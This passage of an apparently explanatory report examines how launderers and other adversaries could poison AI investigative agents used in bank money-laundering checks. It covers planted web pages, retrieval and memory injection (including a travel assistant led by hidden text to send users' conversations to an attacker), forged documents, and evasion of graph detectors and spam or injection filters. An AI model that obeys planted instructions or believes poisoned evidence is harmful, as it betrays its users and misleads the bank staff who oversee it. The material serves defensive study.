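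AI has probably made the fake outlets even cheaper. The Washington Times (2026) reported that another news outlet, the Trib, had traced a fake local news site to a Philadelphia reputation firm. The firm's founder admitted to building 17 AI-driven news sites with more than 3,500 pages. At least one of them used AI to rewrite articles from real outlets and published them under the names of invented reporters.

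Reputation firms still sell control over web pages rather than over what AI systems write. Everything-PR's *Can You Pay to Remove Negative Info From ChatGPT?* (2026), a trade-press review of eight reputation brands, found guarantees of removal from the web but none for AI answers. A launderer may not need a guarantee for AI answers, because an agent that bases its report on a fresh web search can only use the pages that are still there.

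### Getting a false page in front of the model

Planted text has no effect unless the agent reads it, so an attacker must also get it retrieved. PoisonedRAG, the best-known early attack, did this within a fixed collection of documents. It targeted retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system fetches the documents most relevant to a question and a model answers from them. Each planted document had one part that made the system fetch it and another that led the model to the attacker's answer. According to the summary in *TRIS* (2026), five planted documents per question produced that answer more than 90% of the time.

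A later attack, *ToxicRAG* (2026), limits the attacker to one document per question. Other later attacks, such as CorruptRAG and AuthChain, put coherent evidence for the false answer in the document, according to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

These experiments generally assume that the attacker can add documents to the collection. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, point out that this assumption is often unrealistic for private collections. A bank's customer files are an exception, because the bank asks customers to send documents.

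Adding a document doesn't guarantee that the system will fetch it. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested 11 standard collections and found that systems never fetched planted text in ordinary wording in response to natural questions. After they added a short string of words chosen by an optimisation program, systems fetched the text nearly every time, for as little as $0.21 per question. Their text contained instructions, but fetching should work in much the same way for a false statement.

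A launderer may have less trouble than this suggests, because an adverse-media check searches for the customer's name, which any page about the customer will contain. For an obscure import company, only a handful of other pages might be competing for the top ten results.

An adversary can also add text to a page that already ranks well. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov noticed that research agents keep returning to the same few Reddit threads and Wikipedia entries, whatever the exact question. They simulated a change to one such page and found that adding as few as 13 words could be enough for the planted text to reach the agent in 57–76% of runs on a topic and to be cited in 38–51% of the finished reports. The Luxembourg agent can filter out social media profiles, which removes some pages of this kind but also some genuine warnings from victims.

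### How readily models believe it

When a model investigates an obscure customer, it has only the information it finds. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, reproduced that situation by inventing miniature internets, with 15,476 articles about people, companies and events that don't exist. They asked six models 587 questions, ten times each, and let them search and read without limit. In half the runs, they put one false article at the top of the first search's results.

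Adding the false article cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2% and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%. The true articles were still available, and several of them usually supported the right answer, but the models barely searched more. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 searches and page views per question without the false article and 6.61 with it. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. Their scores come from a small sample from one of the four invented worlds, so the exact gap is uncertain, but they show that the questions were answerable.

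These models are well behind those that banks can rent in late 2026. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on shopping advice. The idea came from a Chinese television investigation in March 2026, which invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and posted fake reviews of it online. Several chatbots then recommended the tracker.

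Bi and colleagues added pages promoting invented brands to a collection of 72,039 real web pages. They presented the same false claim in three ways: as a bare assertion, inside an ordinary-looking guide or review, and with apparent proof such as certificates, ratings and test reports. Ten agents answered 120 questions under each condition, with one attempt per question. The table shows how often four of the agents recommended the invented brand after seeing a planted page.

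| Model | Bare claim | Inside a guide or review | With apparent proof | With apparent proof, after a warning about poisoned pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.7% | 59.3% | 69.4% | 60.3% |

Without the warning, the range across all ten agents was 27% to 69%. On average, apparent proof made the agents much worse at recognising that the evidence was unreliable, which Bi and colleagues call the corroboration trap. It didn't fool every model more often, however. With the warning, agents found independent evidence in about 17% of cases, up from 2%. They did so equally often whether or not a claim came with apparent proof, yet they still recommended the invented brand more often when it did (39% against 29%).

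A bank's agent has an alert to make it suspicious, which a shopping assistant doesn't. But the bank's agent has to reach a conclusion about a particular customer, while a shopping assistant can choose another brand.

A single false page can mislead an AI agent almost as often as several. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), agents accepted a made-up claim 88.1% of the time when one of their ten search results supported it, and at least 98.0% of the time when five or more did. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a relevant false passage cut accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, and its rhetorical style made little difference. Irrelevant filler mostly did little harm there. If that holds for bank agents, neutral pages help a launderer by displacing adverse ones or lowering an average, rather than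 by distracting the model.

The named source of a claim affects whether models accept it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting versions of a fact about an invented person or thing, each with a named source. The models generally favoured government bodies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals or social media accounts. The government bodies and newspapers were invented too, so an official-sounding name was enough to influence the models. This is presumably why Eliminalia gave its websites the names of newspapers.

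Repetition overturned even this preference. When Schuster and colleagues showed the models a social media account's version twice, the models chose it over the government's. The effect was nearly as strong when both copies came from the same account as when they came from two different ones. But when a single copy named two accounts as its sources, the models mostly still chose the government's version. They seem to have responded to repeated text rather than to the number of sources. These were fairly small models making forced choices between two tables, so a frontier agent may well do better. Still, a launderer can copy one press release onto twenty websites for almost no money.

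### Why a second look may not help

Banks that rely on human reviewers to catch what the agent misses may have them check only a few cases. Ahn and colleagues tested eight models on adverse-media searches for 47 real businesses. They recommend sending a case to a human only when the agent's confidence is below 70 out of 100. In their test, this rule sent just 6.7% of cases to a human, and the results were about as good as when every case was reviewed.

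But that test had no adversary. In Shah and Ozgur's experiment, the models remained highly confident in the wrong answers they got from the false article. If a bank's agent behaves the same way, poisoned cases will tend to be among the 93% that nobody reviews.

Ahn and colleagues also found that whenever an agent wrongly flagged a business, it cited a real and accessible source. The agents had not invented these citations, but such a source can still be a page on a fake news site. A reviewer who clicks through to check may not see what the agent saw. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) explains that requests from AI agents have recognisable features, so a website can show agents one version of a page and human visitors another.

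### Accusations against somebody else

An agent that took every hostile page seriously would be harder for launderers to fool, but easier to turn against innocent people. Suppose a customer has ten harmless pages, and an enemy gets one false accusation into the top ten. With the invented scores from the dilution example, nine pages score 0.05 and one scores 0.9, so the mean is 0.135, the same as for the fraudster who had removed three of four adverse pages. The individual page scores are also identical, so no formula that uses only those scores can tell the two customers apart. The bank has to find out who published the accusation and whether anything supports it.

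Agents may accept such accusations too readily. Of the findings that Ahn and colleagues counted as wrong, 69% involved real but marginal evidence that a human analyst would have set aside, for example because the case had never gone beyond an allegation. Planted accusations usually don't go beyond an allegation either, because a complaint is much easier to fake than a conviction.

Planting false text also takes little effort. The 13 words added in the Reddit experiment promoted a product or business, but a similar comment could accuse one of fraud. CyberNewswire's *eFAQ Publishes Investigation Into Alleged Scam Activity and Coordinated Reputation Attacks* (2026), a press release, describes a campaign that aimed to influence both search results and AI assistants. According to the release, dozens of accounts, most of them only days old, posted near-identical complaints about hidden subscriptions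 and unauthorised charges on several platforms at once. None of the complaints included a receipt or a screenshot, and most of the accounts soon disappeared.

A press release is weak evidence that complaints are coordinated, because any business with angry customers has a motive to say so. Investigators also struggle to tell from the complaints themselves, since genuine scam victims tend to appear all at once, tell similar stories and open new accounts to do it. A bank that learned to ignore such clusters would miss some real scams.

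### Forged documents

If a bank asks a customer for a contract and the customer sends a forgery, the bank's agent will read it, whereas a fake news site has to rank high enough in search results for the agent to find it. A journalist or a rival might also expose the fake site, but nobody outside the bank will see the forged contract.

Forgery used to take some skill, or the money to hire a forger. A general-purpose AI model can now write an invoice, a supply contract and the accompanying emails in minutes. The experiments on planted web pages give some idea of how convincing such fakes can be. Bi and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write their pages, and Shah and Ozgur used GPT-5 to build their invented worlds.

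Using AI to read documents may also make forgery easier. Many systems give the model only the text extracted from a document, which leaves out crooked stamps, mismatched fonts and signs of editing. The forger then needs only plausible words and numbers. A model that processes the page as an image could still detect these flaws, but a document created from scratch on a computer may have none.

Forged documents can appear to corroborate each other. Northstar might send in a sales ledger, matching invoices and a letter from its supplier, all written by the same person in an afternoon. Schuster and colleagues' results suggest that a certificate from an official-sounding body would make the forgeries more convincing, even if the body doesn't exist.

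It is much less clear how often agents accept forged documents than how often they believe false web pages. Ahn and colleagues tested only web searches. The résumé study counted hidden text but not lies in the visible text. Someone under investigation for money laundering also has a stronger motive to lie than most job applicants.

Northstar made the cash deposits itself, so it knows exactly what total its ledger has to show to match the bank's records. Comparing the customer's documents with those records would catch only a careless forger, such as one whose ledger shows $20,000 of cash sales on a day when the company deposited $28,500.

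## Manipulated transactions and corrupted past decisions

Checking a customer's ledger against the bank's own records helps only if those records give a fair picture of the business. They may not, because a launderer can build a misleading pattern out of payments that the bank records correctly.

### Accurate records, misleading patterns

Structuring is the simplest example. Each of Northstar's three cash deposits could be an ordinary day's takings, but making them all on one day was clumsy, because US banks have to add up a customer's cash deposits for the day. A more patient launderer spreads the deposits over weeks, accounts and people, so the bank has to combine far more records to see the total.

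Many of those accounts belong to money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts, usually for a fee but sometimes because they were deceived. A mule account is hard for an investigative agent to judge because the know-your-customer (KYC) file is genuine. The customer might be a real student at a real address who received £900 and sent most of it to someone else the next day. The suspicious fact is that thirty other accounts, possibly at other banks, paid the same recipient that week. The trail is even harder to follow if a bank along the way has removed names from the payment messages.

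An account that only receives money and passes it on looks odd, so a careful fraudster adds camouflage, which means making ordinary payments, such as rent, groceries and a phone contract, until the account resembles honest ones. This costs little, because the fraudster can use what the account buys. A hijacked account works even better, because it already has years of its owner's honest transactions. Suppose an account makes five payments, all to front companies. If it then makes twenty ordinary purchases, only a fifth of its payments are suspicious, and it may well pass a check of its overall activity.

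### FRAUDAR and the limits of camouflage

In *FRAUDAR*, Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016) sought a way to detect fraud even when fraudsters camouflage it. They studied fake reviews and fake followers, which fraudsters sell using large numbers of accounts they control. Fifty accounts that all praise the same hundred restaurants form an unusually dense cluster of links. The fraudster can add any number of other links as camouflage but can't leave out the links to those restaurants, because the restaurants are paying for them.

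The FRAUDAR algorithm gives each group of accounts and recipients a density score:

density score = total weight of the links inside the group / number of members

If ten mule accounts each pay the same five front companies, and every link has a weight of 1, the 50 links among the group's 15 members give a score of 50/15, or about 3.3. If each mule then makes twenty ordinary purchases, those purchases become four-fifths of its payments. The score stays at about 3.3 because the new links lead out of the group.

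In practice the weights differ. If a recipient has d links in total, each link has a weight of 1/log(d + 5). A payment to a company with 15 payers therefore counts almost four times as much as a payment to a supermarket with 100,000. Without this discount, crowds of honest people who use the same popular businesses could outscore the fraud. The weight depends on the recipient's popularity because, if it depended on the payer's activity, a mule could shrink the weight of its suspicious payments by making more innocent ones.

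Scoring every possible group would take far too long, so FRAUDAR starts with everybody in one group. It removes the member whose links add least to the total, recalculates the score, and repeats until nobody is left. It then returns the group that scored highest along the way. Hooi and colleagues prove that this score is at least half the highest score of any group in the data.

That guarantee limits how much fraud can hide. If FRAUDAR returns a group with a score of g, no group can score more than 2g, so the links between m fraudulent accounts and their n customers have a total weight of at most 2g(m + n). Each customer gets at most m links from these accounts. If those make up at least a share λ of all the customer's links, the customer has at most m/λ links, and each one weighs at least 1/log(m/λ + 5). Dividing the total weight by this minimum gives the limit:

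maximum number of undetected links = 2g(m + n) × log(m/λ + 5)

Hooi and colleagues calculated the limit for TripAdvisor reviews with λ set at one half. If each account can review each business once, 50 fake accounts serving 100 businesses could post 5,000 reviews. To stay hidden, they would have to post fewer than 2% of these, an average of less than one per business, which seems too few to be worth buying.

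The algorithm also found real fraud in a 2009 record of Twitter with 1.47 billion follower links. It picked out 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68% of the possible links between the two groups present. Hooi and colleagues checked a sample by hand and judged 57% of the sampled followers to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended accounts, compared with 12% of randomly chosen users.

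The limit depends on the assumption about λ, that the fraudsters supply a substantial share of each customer's links. This is reasonable for reviews, since one fake review among a thousand makes little difference. It is less safe for laundering, because a front company might have thousands of real customers and only a handful of mules. But the limit rises slowly as λ falls, because λ is inside a logarithm. For 50 accounts, cutting λ from one half to one twentieth raises the limit by about half.

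A bigger problem for a bank is that the limit counts links, not money, and a launderer can send a very large sum through one link. The limit is also looser if the bank's honest customers include very dense groups, such as traders in a wholesale market who all buy from the same suppliers, because g is then high and a fairly dense laundering network can hide below it.

### Later attacks on graph-based detectors

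Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, attacked FRAUDAR and four other detectors by adding fake reviews to Yelp data. They let each detector remove the most suspicious 1% of reviews, then estimated how much the surviving fakes would raise the target businesses' revenue. Against FRAUDAR, this estimated effect was 1.42 for an attack designed to fool a different type of detector, while it was 4.90 for an attack that always posted from the account in the least dense neighbourhood. Picking at random from the fraudster's established accounts worked just as well, so beating FRAUDAR didn't require a sophisticated strategy.

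All of these attacks still had an effect of about 4.9 against the other four detectors, so FRAUDAR did best, though all five performed poorly. The results don't contradict the proof, because reviews from established accounts carry extra weight with customers, and a few influential links can do most of the damage even when the number of links is limited. An old bank account with a long honest history is probably valuable to a launderer for the same reason.

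Many newer detectors are graph neural networks, which learn from labelled examples how fraudulent accounts tend to connect to their neighbours. Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, simulated gangs that add new accounts or other items, with links chosen to make their existing fraud look honest. The attackers could see the network and some of the labels but not the detector, so they developed the attack against a simpler model of their own. The table shows the share of fraudulent items that three detectors missed before and after the attack.

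| Data | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news articles | 48% → 88% | 56% → 89% | 22% → 41% |
| Fake reviews | 30% → 56% | 59% → 94% | 28% → 30% |
| Fraudulent insurance claims | 16% → 19% | 16% → 20% | 16% → 27% |

The attack worked much better for larger gangs. In the fake news data, CARE-GNN missed 59% of articles from the smallest gangs after the attack and 99% of those from the largest.

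The insurance claims are probably the closest of the three to banking, and the attack gained least there against CARE-GNN and PC-GNN. A launderer would also see much less of the network than these attackers did, because a bank's customers see only their own payments. With cryptocurrency, however, anyone can read a public blockchain.

Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, tested money-laundering detectors under worse conditions. Their attacker knew the detector, the whole network and the correct labels, and could redirect any payments to new recipients, up to a fixed number. No real launderer has this much knowledge or control. The attack method penalised changes in the number of small loops, in which money returns to its sender after two or three payments, because a bank that counted these loops might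 notice a sudden change. These optimised attacks did far more damage than simpler changes to the network, but training the detector on attacked data consistently reduced the damage.

A launderer could still automate the rehearsal. *TransXion* (2026), a paper on a set of artificial laundering data, describes a program that edits laundering patterns by adding intermediaries, merging or splitting accounts, and changing amounts or times. A monitoring model scores each version, and the program moves towards versions that are harder to detect. A launderer who built their own monitoring model couldn't be sure that it matched the bank's.

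### Burying investigators in alerts

Catching most of the fraud may not help if the rest does the damage. In Dou and colleagues' tests, four of the five detectors barely reduced the effect on revenue even when they caught 80% of the fake reviews. Many of the fakes they caught came from new accounts with little influence. Staff who can check only the most suspicious items will spend their time on these low-influence fakes and miss the few important ones.

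An adversary can also create alerts about people who have done nothing wrong. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that pools cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders can't easily match deposits to withdrawals. The next day somebody used it to send 0.1 ether, then worth less than $200, to each of many wallets with publicly known owners. Recipients included the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon and Brian Armstrong, who runs the exchange Coinbase. They couldn't refuse the money, because anyone can send funds to an Ethereum wallet without its owner's approval.

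The sender apparently meant the transfers as a joke or a protest, but the lending service Aave blocked some recipients, including the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, from its website after screening software flagged their wallets. In September the Treasury confirmed that its rules technically covered the transfers, though it would not prioritize pursuing recipients who reported them late.

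If a bank treats any contact with tainted money as suspicious, an adversary can trigger an alert about a customer by sending them a tiny tainted payment. The bank could ignore small unsolicited payments, but launderers would then have a reason to move their money in small amounts that look unsolicited. A better approach is to look at what the recipient does next. Somebody who forwards an unexpected 0.1 ether within the hour looks more suspicious than somebody who leaves it untouched, although an innocent person may also spend it without noticing where it came from.

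### Tracing money through real incidents

Telling bystanders from accomplices takes judgement, and AI agents have done it badly in some real cases. Fu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra trace stolen cryptocurrency through 24 past incidents. In one case, labelled ATO, the agent submitted 333 of the 334 recorded transfers as relevant, when only 51 were. Those 51 involved two of the roughly 285 addresses the agent named. In the Bitpoint case, it submitted 49 of the 52 relevant transfers along with 599 irrelevant ones.

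These were the two worst cases of this kind. In the median case, 95% of the transfers the agent submitted were relevant. The amount of irrelevant activity does not fully explain the errors, because in the Bybit case 94% of the transfers the agent submitted were correct, even though fewer than 8% of all transfers in the case were relevant.

Caution can also lead an agent to miss relevant transfers. In the Vulcan Forged case, all 712 transfers the agent submitted were correct, but it missed about a third of the relevant ones. It left some out because the stolen funds had mixed with other money and it couldn't confirm which later transfers carried them. Each of these omissions was defensible, but a thief who mixes funds relies on that caution.

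Agents can also lose evidence after finding it, and BadgerDAO was only the worst case. On average, the agent's queries returned 85% of the relevant transfers, but it submitted only 60%. Fu and colleagues compared four models on Bybit, the largest case, with three runs each. All four retrieved only about 1% to 2% of the relevant transfers. GPT-6 Astra submitted roughly half of those, while the three GPT-5.6 models submitted less than 5%. On average, at least 87% of what each model submitted was correct, so checking the submissions wouldn't have revealed this difference.

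The thieves in these cases, which date from 2018 to 2025, were mostly trying to evade human investigators and ordinary tracing software. Someone who designed the trail around how a particular AI agent works could presumably evade it more effectively.

### How a filter learns the wrong lesson

In the attacks described so far, the adversary has to mislead the investigator again in each case. If the system learns from past cases, a single attack can also affect later ones. Attacks on spam filters showed early on that this takes little access.

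In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that learns from messages labelled as spam or legitimate. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on the mail it receives. Anyone who can email the organisation can then add to the training data.

The attack emails contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. The filter correctly learned that these emails were spam, so it began to treat their words as signs of spam. With 101 such emails added to 10,000 training messages, it misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Most users would stop using a filter that bad, and the spammer's other messages would then reach them.

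The scoring rule explains why 1% was enough. When the training data contain equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, a word's basic score is the share of its appearances that were in spam. Suppose "invoice" appears in 90 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 10 of 5,000 spam messages, for a score of 0.10. An attacker then adds 101 emails containing the word, which raises its count in spam to 111. These emails are only 1% of all messages but more than half of those containing "invoice", so the word's score, adjusted for the extra spam, rises to about 0.55.

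Nelson and colleagues also tried to block a specific message, as a contractor might want to block a rival's bid. They sent spam containing words that the target message was likely to use. Guessing 30% of the words correctly was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the target messages, although they tested only 20 messages.

A promising defence against the dictionary emails was to train the filter with and without each new message and reject any message that made the filter noticeably worse. In a small test, this caught every dictionary email and rejected no ordinary spam. It failed against the targeted attack because that attack affected how the filter handled a message that hadn't arrived yet, so tests on existing mail didn't detect the damage.

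### Wrongful closures as examples

The attack on SpamBayes worked even though every attack email had the correct label. Nelson and colleagues expected an attacker who could get messages labelled as legitimate to do more damage, because spam could then reach the inbox. A wrongful closure gives a launderer the equivalent, a record of real laundering that the bank has labelled innocent.

Banks may use that label to train the model that ranks new alerts. They may also give an investigative agent a few similar closed cases as examples to follow, much as the Co-Investigator design reuses past narratives. Either way, a launderer who gets an alert closed can influence future decisions without access to the bank's systems.

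Suppose Northstar belongs to a network of import companies with forged sales ledgers. The bank closes 100,000 alerts a year, but only 20 of them concern home goods wholesalers with large cash deposits, and 12 of those 20 belong to the network. If the forgeries work, the network has corrupted only 0.012% of the year's decisions, but 60% of the examples that most resemble its next case. An agent that looks up those examples will find that the bank usually accepts a sales ledger as an explanation. It may then close an alert on a thirteenth company, even if that company's forgery is much worse or it hasn't sent a ledger at all.

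The test that caught the dictionary emails would probably miss the twelve wrong closures. Adding them to the training data would hardly change the model's accuracy on the other 99,988 alerts, and might even appear to improve its accuracy on wholesalers, because the bank would be measuring accuracy against the same wrong labels.

The error can also become harder to discover, because a monitoring model that has learned that a pattern is usually innocent raises fewer alerts about it. Investigators then see fewer of these cases, unless random audits bring some back. The drop in alerts looks like progress to the bank's managers, who hoped retraining would reduce false alarms.

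Poisoned labels can also hurt innocent customers. If an enemy keeps sending someone tainted money, that person's file collects alerts. A later investigator may read those alerts as a sign of trouble, even if the bank closed them all. A model trained on escalated cases could also learn to treat victims of this harassment as typical criminals.

### Instructions and false facts in an agent's memory

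Some agents also keep a memory, usually short notes that a model writes at the end of a session and reads at the start of later ones. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025) shows how instructions on a web page can get into these notes. The researchers built a travel assistant on Amazon's Bedrock platform and had a user ask it to read a page with hidden text. Nothing unusual happened in that conversation, but when a model summarised the session, the hidden text caused it to include the attacker's instructions in the summary. The software then added the summary to the agent's own instructions for later sessions, in which the agent secretly sent the user's conversations to the attacker.

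This route is more dangerous than an ordinary prompt injection because the text arrives in a web page, which the agent has some reason to distrust, but the agent later reads it as its own record of what matters. Unit 42 had left Amazon's optional protections switched off, and Amazon considers them effective against this problem. Each user of the test assistant also had a separate memory, so the attack affected only one person. An investigative agent that shared a memory across cases could carry a suspect's text into other customers' files.

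Ordinary companies are already trying to influence what AI assistants remember. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its security researchers had studied 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found over 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, written to add information to assistants' memories. Typically, a company put a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. Clicking it opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which contained instructions to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

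All 31 were real businesses seeking publicity, and one sold security products. A financial blog wanted assistants to remember it as the best source on cryptocurrency. Free software for making such buttons probably explains why so many companies tried this. The figures count attempts, and Microsoft didn't estimate how many succeeded. It said the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier.

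A bank analyst who clicked such a button while checking a company's website could plant the company's opinion of itself in the assistant used for the next check. A bank can search for these links fairly easily because they contain the request, often with words such as "remember" or "trusted source". A false fact, such as a note that Northstar's cash deposits match its forged sales ledger, is harder to find because it contains no such words.

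If the bank later discovers the forgery, deleting the ledger won't undo its effects. The bank has to find every note, closed alert and report that relied on the ledger, and then every decision that relied on those. If it trained a model on the closures, it may also have to correct the labels and retrain the model. It can do all this only if it recorded which evidence each decision used, and a one-sentence explanation for closing an alert is unlikely to include that.

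## Filters and trained resistance, from spam to prompt injection

Tracing every decision that relied on a forged ledger is slow, so a bank would much rather stop poisoned text before its agent acts on it. The most direct defence is to judge the text itself, either by using software to block whatever looks malicious or by training the model to ignore instructions in evidence. Email providers have spent more than twenty years filtering messages from spammers who profit by evading the filters, and their experience is a good guide to how long such defences last.

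### How a spam filter adds up words

Early spam filters relied on hand-written rules. Graham spent about six months working on such rules (*A Plan for Spam*, 2002). A rule that looked only for the word "click" would have caught 79.7% of the spam he had collected, along with 1.2% of his legitimate mail. But the last few per cent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail.

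Graham, a programmer, did much better by counting words. He compared how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and used this to calculate how likely a message containing that word was to be spam. This turned up clues he hadn't thought of, such as the code for bright red text, which was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic word. To judge a new message, the filter combined the probabilities for its fifteen most telling words. It missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail, but he tested it only on his own mail, which he had also used to tune it by trial and error.

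Filters like this are versions of naive Bayes, a method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence and adds the pieces up:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + sum over the words of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each word raises the score if it is more common in spam than in legitimate mail, and lowers it if it is less common. With natural logarithms, a word that appears in 10% of spam and 1% of legitimate messages adds 2.3. A message with a score of zero is equally likely to be spam or legitimate. The filter blocks messages that score above a threshold, which can be zero for this example.

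The weakness is that words typical of legitimate mail cancel out words typical of spam. Suppose a message scores +6, which means odds of about 400 to 1 that it is spam. The spammer adds twelve words that are slightly more common in legitimate mail, each worth −0.5. The score falls to 6 − 12 × 0.5 = 0, and the message gets through. The sales pitch is unchanged, and a human reader would recognise it as spam at once.

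Graham had seen this happen by accident. One spam message got past his filter because it contained "perl", "python" and "morris", words that often appeared in his mail about programming or from a friend. He wasn't very worried, because the same words wouldn't have got the message past most other people's filters. He argued that if each user's filter learned from that user's own mail, spammers would find it hard to write a message that beat them all.

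### What padding cost the spammer

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how much padding a spammer would need. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. The maximum entropy filter also adds up word weights, but it chooses them together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Without an attack, it missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

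Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers were already using them. Adding common English words helped, but it usually took about a thousand or more. Without access to the filter, the best approach was to pick words that were frequent in ordinary writing, such as news articles, but rare in spam. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones got through did better still. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each filter.

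| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Public word lists, no test messages | 112 words | 149 words |
| Quick search with test messages | 59 words (3,083 tests) | 20 words (4,262 tests) |
| Thorough search with test messages | 29 words (61,982 tests) | 9 words (68,987 tests) |

The more accurate filter was much easier to beat once the spammer could test against it, because it put a lot of weight on a few words. A bank that chooses an injection filter by its score on old attacks could likewise end up with the one that is easier to beat.

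Whether the testing was worthwhile depended on how much spam it would help deliver. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million emails delivered, but thought even 10,000 possibly too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. Making the filter answer at random now and then wouldn't help much, since the spammer could send more tests and average the results.

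Retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. Before retraining, naive Bayes blocked 87% less spam under the thorough attack, and the maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. They then padded the spam in a set of 5,000 messages, added the set to the training data with extra weight, and tested the filters again. Both filters recovered fully, and in most cases did slightly better than before the attack.

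That is a good result, but the padding in the second test came from the same word lists as the padding in the training data. The filters had learned those lists, and a spammer could find a different one. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that they were assuming, and hoping, that filters could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

Around 2006, many spammers also put the sales pitch in a picture, where filters that counted words couldn't detect it, and surrounded it with harmless text. Filter makers added software to read the words in pictures, and spammers responded by adding speckles, odd fonts and wavy lines. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) describes how filters got worse as spammers changed tactics, and how expensive it was to collect and label new examples to retrain them. Mail providers came to rely heavily on checking who had sent a message as well as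 what it said.

Still, spam filters work well enough that most people now see little spam. Providers can retrain them often because millions of recipients recognise and report spam. A bank has no such supply of examples. The fraudster who plants an instruction in a payment reference won't report it, and if it works, the case is closed, so staff are unlikely to find it.

### Spam filtering as a game

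Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated the contest between filter and spammer as a game. The filter moves first, by learning from mail that nobody has altered to fool it. The spammer then looks for the cheapest set of changes that would make the filter label a spam message as legitimate, and makes them only if

cost of the cheapest change that flips the label < gain from getting through.

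In an invented example, a message scores 3 above the filter's threshold. Each padding word lowers the score by 0.5 and costs the spammer $2 in lost sales, because it makes the message duller. Misspelling the product's name lowers the score by 2 and costs $5. Deleting the link lowers it by 4 but costs $100, because customers then have no way to buy. Six padding words would be enough, for $12, but the misspelling and two padding words achieve the same for $9. The spammer makes those changes if getting through is worth $50, but if it is worth only $8, the spammer leaves the message alone and the filter blocks it.

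The filter then judges each message on the assumption that the spammer has made the easiest changes. In the spam experiments that Dalvi and colleagues ran, this could do far better than an ordinary filter. It also differs from simply keeping the filter up to date, because methods that follow gradual changes in the data treat those changes as independent of the filter, whereas spammers change their messages in response to it.

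Dalvi and colleagues analyse only one move by each side, though they describe the real contest as never-ending. They also assume that each side knows the other's costs and methods. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the filter perfectly, but they showed how an attacker could learn enough by testing it.

Still, the inequality explains why a filter can be useful even if spammers can beat it. Graham put the response rate for spam at no more than 15 per million messages, so spammers had tiny margins. If a filter forced them to write duller messages, some would go out of business even though their messages got through.

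A launderer's margins are far larger. Rewording a payment reference is free, and getting a case wrongly closed might protect an account that moves hundreds of thousands of pounds. A filter that judges only wording can't make rewording cost more than the launderer stands to gain. But it can make a successful wording hard to find, especially if the launderer never learns which attempts worked. The protection then depends on how many attempts the launderer gets and what each one reveals.

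### Filtering, marking and training against injections

An injection classifier is the closest modern equivalent of a spam filter. It is a model, usually much smaller than the agent, that developers train on examples of planted instructions and ordinary text. It reads each document, web page or database result before the agent acts on it and flags anything that looks like an instruction. Anthropic runs such classifiers, which it calls probes, in many of its products. The operator can update the classifiers without changing the agent.

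These classifiers also share the spam filter's problems. Unfamiliar wording can get past them, as it did at bunq. The spammers' trick of putting words in a picture may also work again if the agent looks at a scanned contract as an image while the classifier reads only the extracted text.

False alarms are also a problem because real injections are rare. In the web study by Khodayari and colleagues, about one page in 124,000 contained one. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent pages would produce about 124 false alarms for every real injection. Bank files also contain many legitimate requests that a classifier could mistake for injections.

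If the bank's software silently drops every page flagged for a suspicious sentence, someone could hide an unfavourable news story from an investigation by posting such a sentence in the comments below it. Sending flagged pages to a person would be safer, but that person would also have to review the false alarms.

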